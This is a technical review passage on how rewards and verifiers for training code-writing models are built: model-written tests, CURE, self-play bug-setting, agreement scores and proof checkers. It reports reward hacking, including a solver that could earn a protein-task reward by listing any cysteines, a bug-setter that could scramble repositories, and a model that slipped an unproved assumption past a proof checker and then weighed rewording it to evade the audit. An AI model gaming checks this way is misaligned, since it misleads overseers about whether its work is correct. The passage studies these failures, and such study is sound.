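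Even with the remedies, the model-written verifiers were still too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official verifiers tend to be too lenient. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the official verifiers for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench and found that 33 accepted an attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong detail. On another 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. They excluded these tasks from the comparison, but if any remaining official verifier is too lenient, a model-written verifier that correctly rejects a bad attempt would be counted as wrong.

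### From agreement to training

Neither benchmark shows whether the generated verifiers train better solvers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues leave this to future work, and Yin and colleagues study only the verifiers. A higher score needn't mean better training: in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the result of training, because the solver learned to exploit some of the verifier's mistakes and avoid others.

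A protein task from Terminal-Bench shows how a verifier can do well on a benchmark and still make a poor reward. The solver must find certain positions in six protein sequences. Qwen Code, the vendor's harness for Qwen3.7-Plus, wrote a verifier that relied on guessed positions and rejected the correct answer. With the same model, Veritas produced a verifier that classified all seven test cases correctly. But it checked only the format and whether each position held cysteine, the building block found at every marked position in the examples. The incorrect test cases had either no answer or a damaged copy of the right one, so none contained a plausible wrong guess. A solver in training could get the reward every time by listing any cysteines.

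Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards from model-written answer keys, though not for code. On a task where a fixed rule defined the right answers, the model-written key contained 93% of them, and training with it gave accuracy 1.9 points lower than training with the complete key. On a vocabulary task the loss was 18.5 points, but the standard for that task was a dictionary database that omits some real synonyms. The model-written keys did worse in all six pairs of runs on both tasks. Answer keys for words are much simpler than verifiers for bank databases or bug fixes, so these losses don't predict how much a solver would lose with the verifiers in either benchmark.

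## Training the solver and the test writer together

Developers can train a model to write tests much as they train it to solve tasks. If a solver and a test writer improved each other, training might need fewer tests from people or from stronger models. That would matter most for the strongest model, because no stronger model exists to write its tests.

### The bootstrapping problem

The difficulty with the strongest model rests on four premises:

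1. Tests must be reliable on tasks where the solver isn't.
2. A stronger model can supply such tests.
3. The strongest model has no stronger model above it.
4. The strongest model's own reliability came partly from human tests and data.

If all four hold, progress at the frontier still depends on people, and tests from stronger models only help weaker models catch up.

The first premise is stronger than training requires. When test errors are random, a solver still learns as long as the tests accept correct programs more often than wrong ones. However, a test writer that closely resembles the solver probably makes many of the same mistakes, and repeated mistakes do more damage than random ones.

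The second premise is too optimistic, because a model can excel at solving tasks and still write poor tests. On VerifierBench, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted only 67% of valid solutions. A developer may therefore run short of good tests well below the frontier.

The third premise is true by definition, but the judge doesn't have to be a stronger model. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses a formal verifier, a program that checks a proof that code meets its specification. A model may also be able to find the right output for one input when it can't solve the whole problem. For example, it might fail to write a fast program for trees of 100,000 nodes but still work out that the three-node tree gives 23.

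The fourth premise is about how the model gained its ability, which doesn't determine what further training requires. A model could learn to write tests using problems that have human solutions, then write tests for harder problems that have none. It is not yet known how much ground truth from outside the model this would require.

### One table of passes and failures

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called CURE, in which one model writes both programs and tests. Each training problem comes with some supplied tests. The method works like this:

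1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for the problem. Each test is an input with an expected output.
2. A computer runs every program on every generated test and every supplied test, and records the passes and failures in a table.
3. A program earns one point for each supplied test it passes.
4. A program counts as correct if it passes all the supplied tests, and as wrong otherwise.
5. A generated test that accepts every correct program earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. A generated test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each wrong program it accepts.
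6. The training algorithm compares programs with programs and tests with tests, much as GRPO does, and updates the model on both jobs.

For the small problem about sums of two positive even numbers, part of the table might look like this:

| Generated test | Correct program | Program that prints YES for every even number | Program that always prints NO | Reward for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
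| 8 with YES | Pass | Pass | Fail | +1 |
| 2 with NO | Pass | Fail | Pass | +1 |
| 5 with NO | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| 2 with YES (a mistake) | Fail | Pass | Fail | −1 |

The test with 5 is correct but earns no reward, because every program passes it. If tests earned a reward just for accepting correct programs, the model could get that reward by writing easy tests like this one.

### When more tests help

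The rule for rewarding tests comes from a theorem about choosing between two programs, one correct and one wrong. Each program scores one point for every generated test it passes, and the higher score wins. The theorem depends on this quantity:

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct.
- p_01 is the probability that the wrong program passes a correct test.
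- p_00 is the probability that the wrong program passes a wrong test.

The theorem assumes that the correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The first term, p_u(1 − p_01), is then the probability that only the correct program passes a test. The second term, (1 − p_u)p_00, is the probability that only the wrong program passes. On all other tests the two programs tie. So μ is the correct program's average lead per test, which is also the gap J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) for a single generated test.

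If μ is positive, the chance that the correct program wins approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. If μ is negative, it approaches zero. Two sets of invented numbers show the difference:

0.6 × (1 − 0.4) − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.36 − 0.08 = 0.28

0.2 × (1 − 0.4) − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 − 0.40 = −0.28

In the first case, 60% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs rarely pass the incorrect ones. In the second, only 20% are correct, and wrong programs pass half of the incorrect ones. The table gives the chance that the correct program scores strictly higher, assuming the tests are independent.

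| Number of tests | μ = 0.28 | μ = −0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 12% |
| 4 | 70% | 11% |
| 16 | 95% | 3% |

Wang and colleagues also prove that for positive μ and m tests, the chance is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). This bound is very loose. At μ = 0.28, it reaches 95% only at 306 tests, although 16 are enough.

Counting passes is more likely to fail when few tests are correct, when the problem is ambiguous, or when there are only two possible outputs. With two outputs, a wrong program has a good chance of matching a wrong test, whereas if the answer is a large number, the two are unlikely to have the same wrong answer by accident.

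Wang and colleagues compared their reward with a simpler one based only on whether a test accepts all correct programs. With the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong tests. With the full reward, these rates fell to 36.5% and 9.1%. Both decreases raise μ, but wrong programs still passed more than a third of the correct tests.

### Mistakes that programs and tests share

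The theorem assumes that test results are independent of each other and that whether a wrong program passes a test depends only on whether the test is correct. When the same model writes the programs and the tests, one misreading can affect both.

Suppose the model often overlooks the word "positive". It writes the program that prints YES for every even number. Of its tests, 80% are correct but never use the input 2, and the other 20% pair 2 with YES. The even-number program passes every test, so p_01 and p_00 are both 1:

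μ = 0.8 × (1 − 1) − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2

Four out of five tests are correct, but none of them can put the correct program ahead. A single test with the input 2 puts the wrong program ahead, and a set of 16 tests contains at least one of these 97% of the time.

An average μ can hide this. If the model's other wrong programs pass 40% of correct tests and 20% of wrong ones, their μ is 0.44. If half of all its wrong programs are the even-number program, the average μ is 0.12. A developer who measured only the average would expect more tests to help, but adding tests would make the even-number program more likely to win.

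Xu and colleagues, whose paper gives the standard all-or-nothing reward for code, prove a similar theorem that avoids the averaging problem. For every wrong candidate program, the chance that a test is correct and rejects the program must exceed the chance that a test is wrong. For the even-number program, these chances are 0% and 20%, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the example with μ = 0.28, the chances are 36% and 40%, so the theorem gives no guarantee even though more tests would help.

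Their proof also assumes independent tests. They suggest treating dependent tests as a smaller number of independent ones. This is a reasonable correction for tests that nearly duplicate each other, but it doesn't help when a shared misreading makes the tests favour the wrong program, because counting fewer tests doesn't change which program they favour.

Another approach is to make the tests exercise more of the code. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, derive a minimum accuracy for generated tests. Even with unlimited independent test suites, the share of correct tests must be at least 1/(1 + c), where c is the average share of branches covered. This minimum is 50% with full coverage and 67% with half. They therefore give a higher reward to tests that pass on a correct program and cover more of its branches. However, tests with full coverage can still miss a mistake, as the even-number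 example showed earlier.

### What CURE still needs from outside

CURE uses no human solution code, an advantage over other methods of training test writers, which need a correct program for every problem. But it relies on the supplied tests to determine which programs count as correct, and each program's reward depends only on those tests.

A gap in the supplied tests also affects what the test writer learns. Suppose those tests contain only 8 with YES and 5 with NO. The even-number program passes both, so it counts as correct. The generated test that pairs 2 with NO then appears to reject a correct program. It also accepts the program that always prints NO, so its reward falls from +1 to −1. The mistaken test that pairs 2 with YES gets 0. Training would then push the model away from the only test in the table that reveals the even-number program's mistake.

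The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) also notes that CURE can do without ground-truth code but still depends on reference supervision. In CURE's experiments, this supervision came from about 4,500 of the easier problems in CodeContests.

Wang and colleagues trained three models and evaluated them on five benchmarks. The table shows averages over the five, before and after training. "Best of 16" means the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests and submitted the program that passed the most tests.

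| Model | Generated tests that are correct | Problems solved on the first attempt | Problems solved with best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

The tests improved far more than the programs. On Codeforces problems, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, but it solved only 12.1% of the problems after training. So a model can write mostly correct tests for problems it usually can't solve. However, the tests may be fairly easy, because the model was instructed to choose inputs whose outputs it could work out with confidence.

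Qwen3, the strongest of the three models at coding, gained the least. It trained for only 50 steps, compared with 350 for the others, so the comparison doesn't show that the method stops working on stronger models. The best-of-16 figures also come from one run per benchmark.

Wang and colleagues then used the trained Qwen3 model to write tests for another solver. They trained Qwen2.5-14B for 150 steps, once with supplied tests as the reward and once with tests from Qwen3, and report comparable gains in first-attempt accuracy, test accuracy and best-of-16 results. This shows that generated tests can replace supplied ones for this solver. It doesn't solve the bootstrapping problem, because the smaller Qwen3 model was already a much better programmer and had learned to write tests with the help of supplied ones. Qwen3 solved 64.9% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 35.8% for the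 solver before training.

### How other methods decide which tests are good

Several other methods train a test writer on the results of running code. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains one to write tests that faulty programs fail, and *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains one to write code that does the testing. Test Cases Scaling, by Xu and colleagues, has two stages. UTRL trains two models against each other, and Sol-Ver (from *Learning to Solve and Verify*) relies on agreement between a model's own programs and tests.

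| Method | Tests that training reinforces | Ground truth during training | Does the solver learn too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Accept correct programs and reject wrong ones | Supplied tests | Yes, same model |
| ATGen | Give the right output, with a further reward for breaking a faulty program | A correct program and human-written tests | No |
| HarnessLLM | Pass a correct program and fail a faulty one | A correct program | No |
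| Test Cases Scaling | Give the right output at first; later, also break one of the solver's wrong programs | A correct program and supplied tests | Yes, same model |
| UTRL | Catch the other model's mistakes | Reference programs | Yes, separate model |
| Sol-Ver | Agree with a program the model wrote | None | Yes, same model |

Unlike CURE, most of these methods need a correct program for each problem. They can check a generated test directly by running that program on the test's input.

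### Test Cases Scaling

Xu and colleagues train the test writer in two stages because, when rewarded only for breaking wrong programs, it earned the reward too rarely at first. A weak model seldom finds an input that exposes a mistake and also predicts the right output for it. In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if a correct program produces the expected output and the test isn't copied from the examples in the problem statement. The second stage begins once about 75% of the tests succeed. Each test must then also break a particular wrong program from the solver's recent attempts.

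The solver's reward comes only from the dataset's tests throughout training, so a bad generated test can't directly reward a wrong program. The solver supplies new mistakes for the test writer to find.

To find out whether learning to solve problems and learning to write tests help each other, Xu and colleagues trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one only to solve, one only to write tests, and one to do both. The table gives their results on LiveCodeBench. For the last column, each model wrote 32 programs with one test each, and the program that passed the most tests became the answer.

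| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved after choosing by its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.38% | 22.00% |
| Solving only | 18.53% | 21.05% |
| Writing tests only | 15.95% | 23.26% |
| Both | 20.63% | 27.47% |

With the same number of steps, joint training beat training on solving alone by about two points in first-attempt accuracy and by more than six points after choosing among programs. Training on solving alone barely improved the model's tests, which supports the objection that a better solver isn't automatically a better test writer.

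Joint training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy from 28.56% to 37.03%. Using the model's own tests to choose among its solutions raised accuracy to 48.79%, and adding LiveCodeBench's public tests raised it to 54.75%. The benchmark has only 2.64 public tests per problem on average, so a few reliable tests still helped alongside 32 generated ones.

Increasing the number of generated tests from 32 to 128 raised the result without public tests only from 48.79% to 50.53%. Under the theorem's assumptions, four times as many tests should remove most of the remaining wrong choices. The gain may be small because many failures are on problems where none of the 32 programs is correct, so no test can help, or because the extra tests repeat the same mistakes. The result doesn't show which matters more.

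### Tests against other models' mistakes

ATGen gives its test writer a problem and a faulty program. The test writer earns a reward if the test's expected output matches that of a correct program, and a further reward if the faulty program fails the test. Once the test writer can write a test that the faulty program fails, another model, GPT-4o-mini, writes new attempts at the problem. ATGen looks for an attempt that passes the latest generated test but fails the human-written tests, and uses it as the next faulty program.

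Li and colleagues describe this as an adversarial loop, but GPT-4o-mini doesn't learn anything from it. The method samples ordinary attempts and keeps the ones whose mistakes the test missed. They evaluated the test writers on 911 pairs of problems and faulty programs:

| Test writer | Tests with the right output | Tests with the right output that also expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 26.6% | 14.4% |
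| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on fixed faulty programs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with new faulty programs | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning with a correct program as the judge. Finding new faulty programs added about three points.

In one version, Li and colleagues rewarded the test writer for choosing inputs that could expose a fault, even if it predicted the wrong output. Only 30.1% of its tests exposed the fault, but 62.6% would have done so with the correct outputs. The test writer often had trouble working out the correct output, which human-written programs supply in methods such as HardTests.

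Li and colleagues also used ATGen's tests as the reward for a 3-billion-parameter solver, which did better than solvers trained with tests from two other models. They conclude that generated tests can replace human-written ones. But models wrote all the tests in this experiment, so it doesn't show how the solver would compare with one trained with human-written tests. As in the CURE experiment, the test writer was stronger than the solver.

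HarnessLLM avoids predicting outputs by hand. Its test writer produces a test harness, made up of one piece of code that generates inputs and another that checks the program's outputs. For a program that sorts numbers, the checking code can confirm that the result is in order and contains the original numbers. This code doesn't need a stored answer, so it works on as many inputs as the generator can produce.

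A harness receives a reward of 1 if a correct program passes and the faulty one fails. It receives 0.1 if its inputs are valid and make the two programs give different outputs but its checking code gives the wrong verdict, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues first trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate successful harnesses written by the 32-billion-parameter version, then trained it further with GRPO using this reward.

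The table shows how often each test writer exposed a fault without rejecting the correct program, on LiveCodeBench problems.

| Test writer | Faults from a 1.5B model | Faults from a 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, stored outputs | 54.8% | 23.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, stored outputs | 65.1% | 33.3% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, harnesses | 69.9% | 37.2% |

The small model outperformed its teacher, but only the small model was trained with a correct program to learn from. Success fell by nearly half on faults from the stronger 14-billion-parameter model. The training data contained only faults from weaker models, while the new faults came from programs that passed more of the official tests. The drop is consistent with better solvers making subtler mistakes.

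Even so, the small test writer helped solvers stronger than itself. Liu and colleagues had each solver write eight programs per problem and used the harnesses to choose one. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.7% for the untrained Qwen3-4B solver, from 60.2% to 66.6% for the 14-billion-parameter version and from 63.5% to 69.5% for the 32-billion-parameter one. This is the best evidence here that a model can write useful tests for a stronger one.

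The evidence has two limits. The harnesses were used to choose among finished programs, not to reward a solver during training, when it could learn to exploit their mistakes. Training the test writer also required correct programs and a larger teacher model. Liu and colleagues call the need for correct programs a limitation and suggest training first on simple tasks that have them, then on harder ones that don't. That would directly test the fourth premise of the bootstrapping argument.

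### UTRL and Sol-Ver

UTRL is closer to a contest between two models. According to *RM -RF* (2026), one learns to write tests that catch bugs in the other's programs, while the other learns to write programs that pass those tests. *RM -RF* reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1 and a model trained by imitation. *LLM-Based Test Generation* notes that the training still uses reference programs. These are important because a test writer rewarded only for making programs fail could demand wrong outputs.

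Sol-Ver uses no reference programs or supplied tests. Llama 3.1 8B writes about 103,000 problems and several programs for each one. It also writes test inputs and chooses each expected output by a vote among its own answers. If a program passes all the tests for its problem, the method treats both the program and the tests as correct.

The researchers then train the model, first to imitate the programs and tests that agree, and then to prefer them to programs that failed the tests and expected outputs that lost the vote. They repeat the cycle with the improved model.

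*Learning to Solve and Verify* reports average relative gains of 19.63% in solving and 17.49% in test-writing on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. A relative gain of 20% would raise a score from 30% to 36%. The benchmarks' tests came from outside the training loop, which makes the gains more convincing than rising agreement between the model's own programs and tests would be.

Training one model to write both programs and tests comes closest to training without outside judgement, but it is also the most vulnerable to shared mistakes. If the model misreads a problem the same way in both jobs, Sol-Ver trains it to prefer the wrong program to a correct one. Sol-Ver's gains suggest that programs and tests that agreed were correct often enough to help an 8-billion-parameter model, but they don't show how long a model can keep improving this way.

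## Rewards without supplied tests

CURE still needs supplied tests for every training problem. Other methods save human work by doing without them, but they still need a way to decide which solutions are right. They use the results of running code, agreement among the model's own programs, or mathematical proof.

### Letting Python supply the answer

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play, in which a model sets tasks for itself and learns from solving them. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Each task hides one of these three from the solver. For example, if the program squares a number and the input is 3, a task might show the solver both and hide the output, 9.

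| Hidden piece | What the solver must do | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Predict the result of running the program on 3 | 9 |
| Input | Find an input that gives 9 | 3 or −3 |
| Program | Write a program from some examples and a short description | The right outputs on further examples |

Python must run the program without errors, and two runs must give the same output. The model gets no reward for setting a task that the solver always or never completes. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so hard but solvable tasks earn the most. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

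When the task hides the input or the output, the verdict is almost certain to be right, because it depends only on what the program does. Verdicts are less reliable when the task hides the program, because the model writes the program's description and nothing checks it. Suppose a program returns the second of two numbers, but the model describes it as returning the larger. A solver that follows the description returns 7 for the pair (7, 4) and fails, because the stored output is 4.

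Running a program in Python also doesn't show whether it does what a person wanted. In the small problem about sums of two positive even numbers, the mistaken program prints YES for 2. If the task is to predict that program's output, YES is correct, although it is the wrong answer to the original problem. *Absolute Zero* can therefore teach a model how code behaves, but it has no way to check code against a request.

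The best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is 1.8 points above the best earlier model trained on curated tasks, but the two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares models with the same starting point.

| Starting model | Before training | After self-play | Best result with curated tasks |
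|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Self-play scored clearly higher from one starting point and one or two points lower from the others, which is still a good result for training without any human tasks. The training also improved performance in mathematics, where the coding model gained 15.2 points, compared with 5.0 in coding. Larger coding models gained more overall, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. All these models had learned from human text and code before self-play began, so "zero" describes only the last stage of their training.

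### Breaking software and repairing it

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue for self-play in real repositories. They use the thought experiment of someone who can interact only with Python and might learn every detail of the language, but not what real software projects contain. They also share the view that training can't depend on human curation indefinitely.

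Their method, from December 2025, starts with a repository whose code runs. The developer supplies no bug reports, no list of tests and no instructions for running them. One model plays two roles, bug-setter and solver:

1. The bug-setter explores the repository, chooses test files and works out how to run them. It writes a script to run the tests and a program to read the results.
2. It breaks the code, either by deleting parts of it or by undoing changes recorded in the project's history. It also makes whatever small repairs the project needs to keep running.
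3. It deletes or weakens tests that reveal the damage.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the chosen tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail on the broken code, and that weakening the tests hides some of the failures. Restoring any one of the damaged files must also make at least one failing test pass, which shows that every file contributes to the bug.
5. The solver receives the broken code, the weakened tests and a list of the changes that would restore the tests. This list is its only description of the bug. The method deletes the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code.
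6. The solver typically makes eight attempts. After each one, the method restores the original test files and runs them. The solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.
7. Some failed repairs become new bugs, since programmers also introduce bugs while trying to fix something. The method goes no further than this second round, to avoid repeating bugs it already has.

Training then updates the model on both roles. The tests that the bug-setter removed work like fail-to-pass tests, but the solver can read them. It therefore never has to guess names or wording, as it would on some SWE-Gym tasks.

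### Rewarding the bug-setter

The bug-setter earns −1 if its bug fails the automatic checks. If the bug passes and a share s of the repair attempts succeeds, the reward is

1 − (1 + α)s if 0 < s < 1, and −α if s is 0 or 1.

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8:

| Successful repairs, out of 8 | Bug-setter's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1 − 1.8 × 1/8 = 0.775 |
| 4 | 1 − 1.8 × 1/2 = 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 − 1.8 × 7/8 = −0.575 |
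| 8 | −0.8 |

The table seems to favour bugs that the solver repairs one time in eight, but those are risky. If each attempt has a 1/8 chance of success, all eight fail 34% of the time, and the bug-setter then gets −0.8. For a chance p of success on each attempt, the expected reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

This comes to 0.16 at p = 1/8 and peaks at 0.37 when p is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target for p at around 0.2. Either way, the bug-setter does best with bugs that the solver repairs roughly once in four or five attempts.

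A simpler reward that ignored this feedback, giving +1 to any bug that passed the checks and −1 to the rest, worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the bug-setter what makes a bug hard.

The instructions for breaking the code made more difference. Given only a request for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least. Deleting whole sections of code worked better, and combining deletions with changes from the project's history worked best. Continuing to make new bugs also worked better than training the solver only on a fixed set from earlier self-play.

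### Comparison with human data

After Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, its success rate was 10.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than before the training.

They also trained the same model on the same repositories using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The self-play model scored higher than this second model on both benchmarks throughout training. This is surprising, because the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, while self-play had described them only with tests. Measurement error on SWE-bench Verified is typically about two points, so a small lead at one step would mean little, but a lead that lasts the whole run is more convincing.

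The comparison doesn't show that human tests are unnecessary. Wei and colleagues say their method needs no human-labelled issues or tests, and it's true that a developer doesn't have to supply them for each task. But the automatic checks require every test file the bug-setter uses to exist in the original repository, and those tests must pass on the original code. A repository without tests would therefore fail the checks. In an ordinary repository, people wrote both the tests and the code, so the method still uses their tests to judge repairs, and their code proves that a correct repair exists.

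The method replaces the work of turning repositories into tasks. This saves substantial effort, because few pull requests survive the usual filters. But the reward still has the same gaps as the project's own tests, so a solver can earn the full reward without restoring a deleted feature that no test uses.

Wei and colleagues also explain why self-play may not keep improving a programmer as it did players of Go and chess. A clever bug-setter can earn its highest reward without teaching the solver anything. If it could change the final tests, it could make them pass at random with whatever probability earns the most reward. If the tests were fixed, it could make the code fail at random and scramble the whole repository so that the solver can't find the fault.

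A less capable bug-setter could keep setting one narrow kind of task and adjust only its length, like a teacher who sets longer and longer multiplication problems. Wei and colleagues note that *Absolute Zero* has the same weakness. They recommend using a wide range of real repositories and keeping the bug-setter close to its original instructions. On this view, human code is valuable partly because it keeps the tasks varied and realistic.

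### Agreement among the model's own programs

If a mathematics problem has no answer key, a developer can have the model solve it many times and reward the most common answer. For code, the developer can similarly run the model's programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs.

Xu, Chen and colleagues used agreement between programs as the reward in test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the problems it has to solve without giving it the answers. For each problem, the model writes 10 inputs without expected outputs, and the method adds the example inputs from the problem statement. The model then writes 16 programs. Each program's score is the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output among the 16.

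For the small problem about even numbers, suppose the model writes eight programs, and five of them overlook the word "positive":

| Input | Five mistaken programs | Three correct programs | Most common output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | YES | YES | YES |
| 5 | NO | NO | NO |
| 3 | NO | NO | NO |
| 2 | YES | NO | YES |
| Score | 1.00 | 0.75 | |

GRPO turns these scores into +0.77 for each mistaken program and −1.29 for each correct one. Because it measures scores against the spread within the group, the correct programs lose as much for disagreeing on one input as they would for disagreeing on all four. Only the input 2 reveals the mistake, but including it makes training worse by rewarding the mistaken programs. Without it, all eight programs would score 1.00 and the solver would learn nothing.

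In an example from Xu and colleagues, 16 programs agreed on all 10 generated inputs, but some were still wrong. The task is to add up 1 + N + N² + … + N^M and print "inf" if the total exceeds a billion. The generated inputs included N = 2 with M = 20 and with M = 30. For N = 2 and M = 29, the total is 1,073,741,823, and two programs printed that number instead of "inf".

They also compared the agreement scores with LiveCodeBench's hidden tests:

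| Programs | Wrong, 4B model | Wrong, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the most common output on every input | 44.2% | 51.9% |
| Gave it on at most half of the inputs | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Before training, about 74% of both models' attempts were wrong, compared with about half of the programs with full agreement. Full agreement is therefore some evidence that a program is correct, but low agreement is much stronger evidence that it is wrong. Adding inputs helped up to a point, but doubling them from 10 to 20 barely improved how well the scores separated correct programs from wrong ones.

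Xu and colleagues therefore designed a method that never deliberately rewards agreement. It ranks the programs in each group by score, ignores the top half and trains the model mainly against the rest. It also limits how random the model's choices can become, because a similar method without this limit eventually made the model collapse. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model on the LiveCodeBench problems it was trained on.

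| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| GRPO with the problems' public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| GRPO with agreement scores | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| Penalties for low agreement | 36.7% | 46.3% |

With ordinary GRPO, agreement was a much worse reward than a few real tests. It also reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts, because the model increasingly repeated its most common solutions. The penalty method did better than using the public tests as the reward, but it changed the training algorithm as well as the reward, so the result doesn't show that agreement is better evidence than tests.

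The gains from the penalty method seem real. They were similar in three separate runs, and average first-attempt success on three other benchmarks rose from 13.8% to 25.4%. But Xu and colleagues ran the models with their reasoning mode switched off, so part of the improvement may come from ability the models already had but weren't using.

The penalties don't solve shared mistakes. In the example above, the three correct programs rank at the bottom, so the method still trains against them. Expected outputs from the same model may not be an independent check either. When Xu and colleagues had the untrained model write 32 complete tests per problem and chose among 32 programs by their shared pattern of passes, success rose only from 26.0% to 29.1%. A perfect choice would have given 35.9%.

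### How a proof can judge code

A proof checker provides a standard of correctness outside the model, which agreement does not. It compares a program with a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and accepts the program only if it can prove that the specification holds for every allowed input.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, published in October, give the example of finding a number in a list. The program returns a position i, counting from 0, or the length of the list if the number isn't there. The specification has three conditions:

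- i is between 0 and the length of the list.
- If i is less than the length, the entry at position i is the wanted number.
- No entry before position i is the wanted number.

A simple program looks at each entry in turn and stops at the first match. The checker can't run it on every possible list, so the proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true as the loop runs. The invariant here is that no entry before the current position is the wanted number. It is true at the start because nothing comes before position 0, and it stays true because the program moves on only if the current entry doesn't match. When the loop stops, the invariant gives the third condition. This argument works for lists of any length, which no set of test cases could cover.

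Such proofs are hard to write, so an all-or-nothing reward can leave the solver with nothing to learn from. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit equal to the weighted share of the conditions that the checker can prove. An attempt earns about 0.67 if the checker proves two of the three conditions above. A complete proof earns 1, plus a bonus of 2.

A solver could also cheat by weakening the specification, or by adding an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. A separate audit looks for both and overrules the checker:

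| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or less |

The audit was needed because, on one task whose specification no program could satisfy, the model added an assumption and the checker accepted the result. After the audit penalized this, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

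Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write programs and proofs together, then tested it on unseen tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the language Dafny. The share of tasks with a complete, honest proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With an all-or-nothing reward and otherwise identical conditions, the share reached 71.0%, so most of the improvement depended on partial credit. Models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gained only 8 to 13 percentage points and finished between 27% and 53%.

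The 93.5% somewhat overstates the model's performance, because Ma and colleagues chose the version that did best on the test tasks and used a second model, trained only to write proofs, to help finish the work. Without the second model, the result was 88.7%. On a collection of tasks in Rust, a language that the training didn't include, the share of complete proofs rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, which suggests that the model learned more than patterns specific to one benchmark.

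### Who writes the specification

All of this training used fixed specifications, and people had written the ones for DafnyBench. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, not that the specification is correct. Suppose the writer of the list example forgets the third condition. A program that always returns the length of the list, without reading any entries, would meet the other two, because the first allows the length as an answer and the second applies only to smaller values of i. The checker would then correctly prove that this useless program meets the specification for every possible list.

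Specifications for real software are much harder to write. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, September 2026) built formal versions of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one, from the plotting library matplotlib, a user complains that a chart's axis doesn't stretch to show a whole histogram. The specification describes a box that must contain every data point, and each side of the box must touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would pass for any data, and the histogram could appear tiny.

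AI agents wrote these specifications with access to extensive human work: the issue, the merged fix and the project's tests. They had to consider whether a program could meet the specification and still fail a test. The original faulty code had to fail the proof, and other models tried to write wrong programs that would pass it. Even so, *SWE-Proof* acknowledges that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what people meant in ordinary language.

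The paper then reports how Claude Opus 4.8 performed without that help. The model resolved 85.0% of tasks when given only the issue and 95.1% when given a correct specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with the issue alone, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. The most common fault was specifying only part of the required behaviour.

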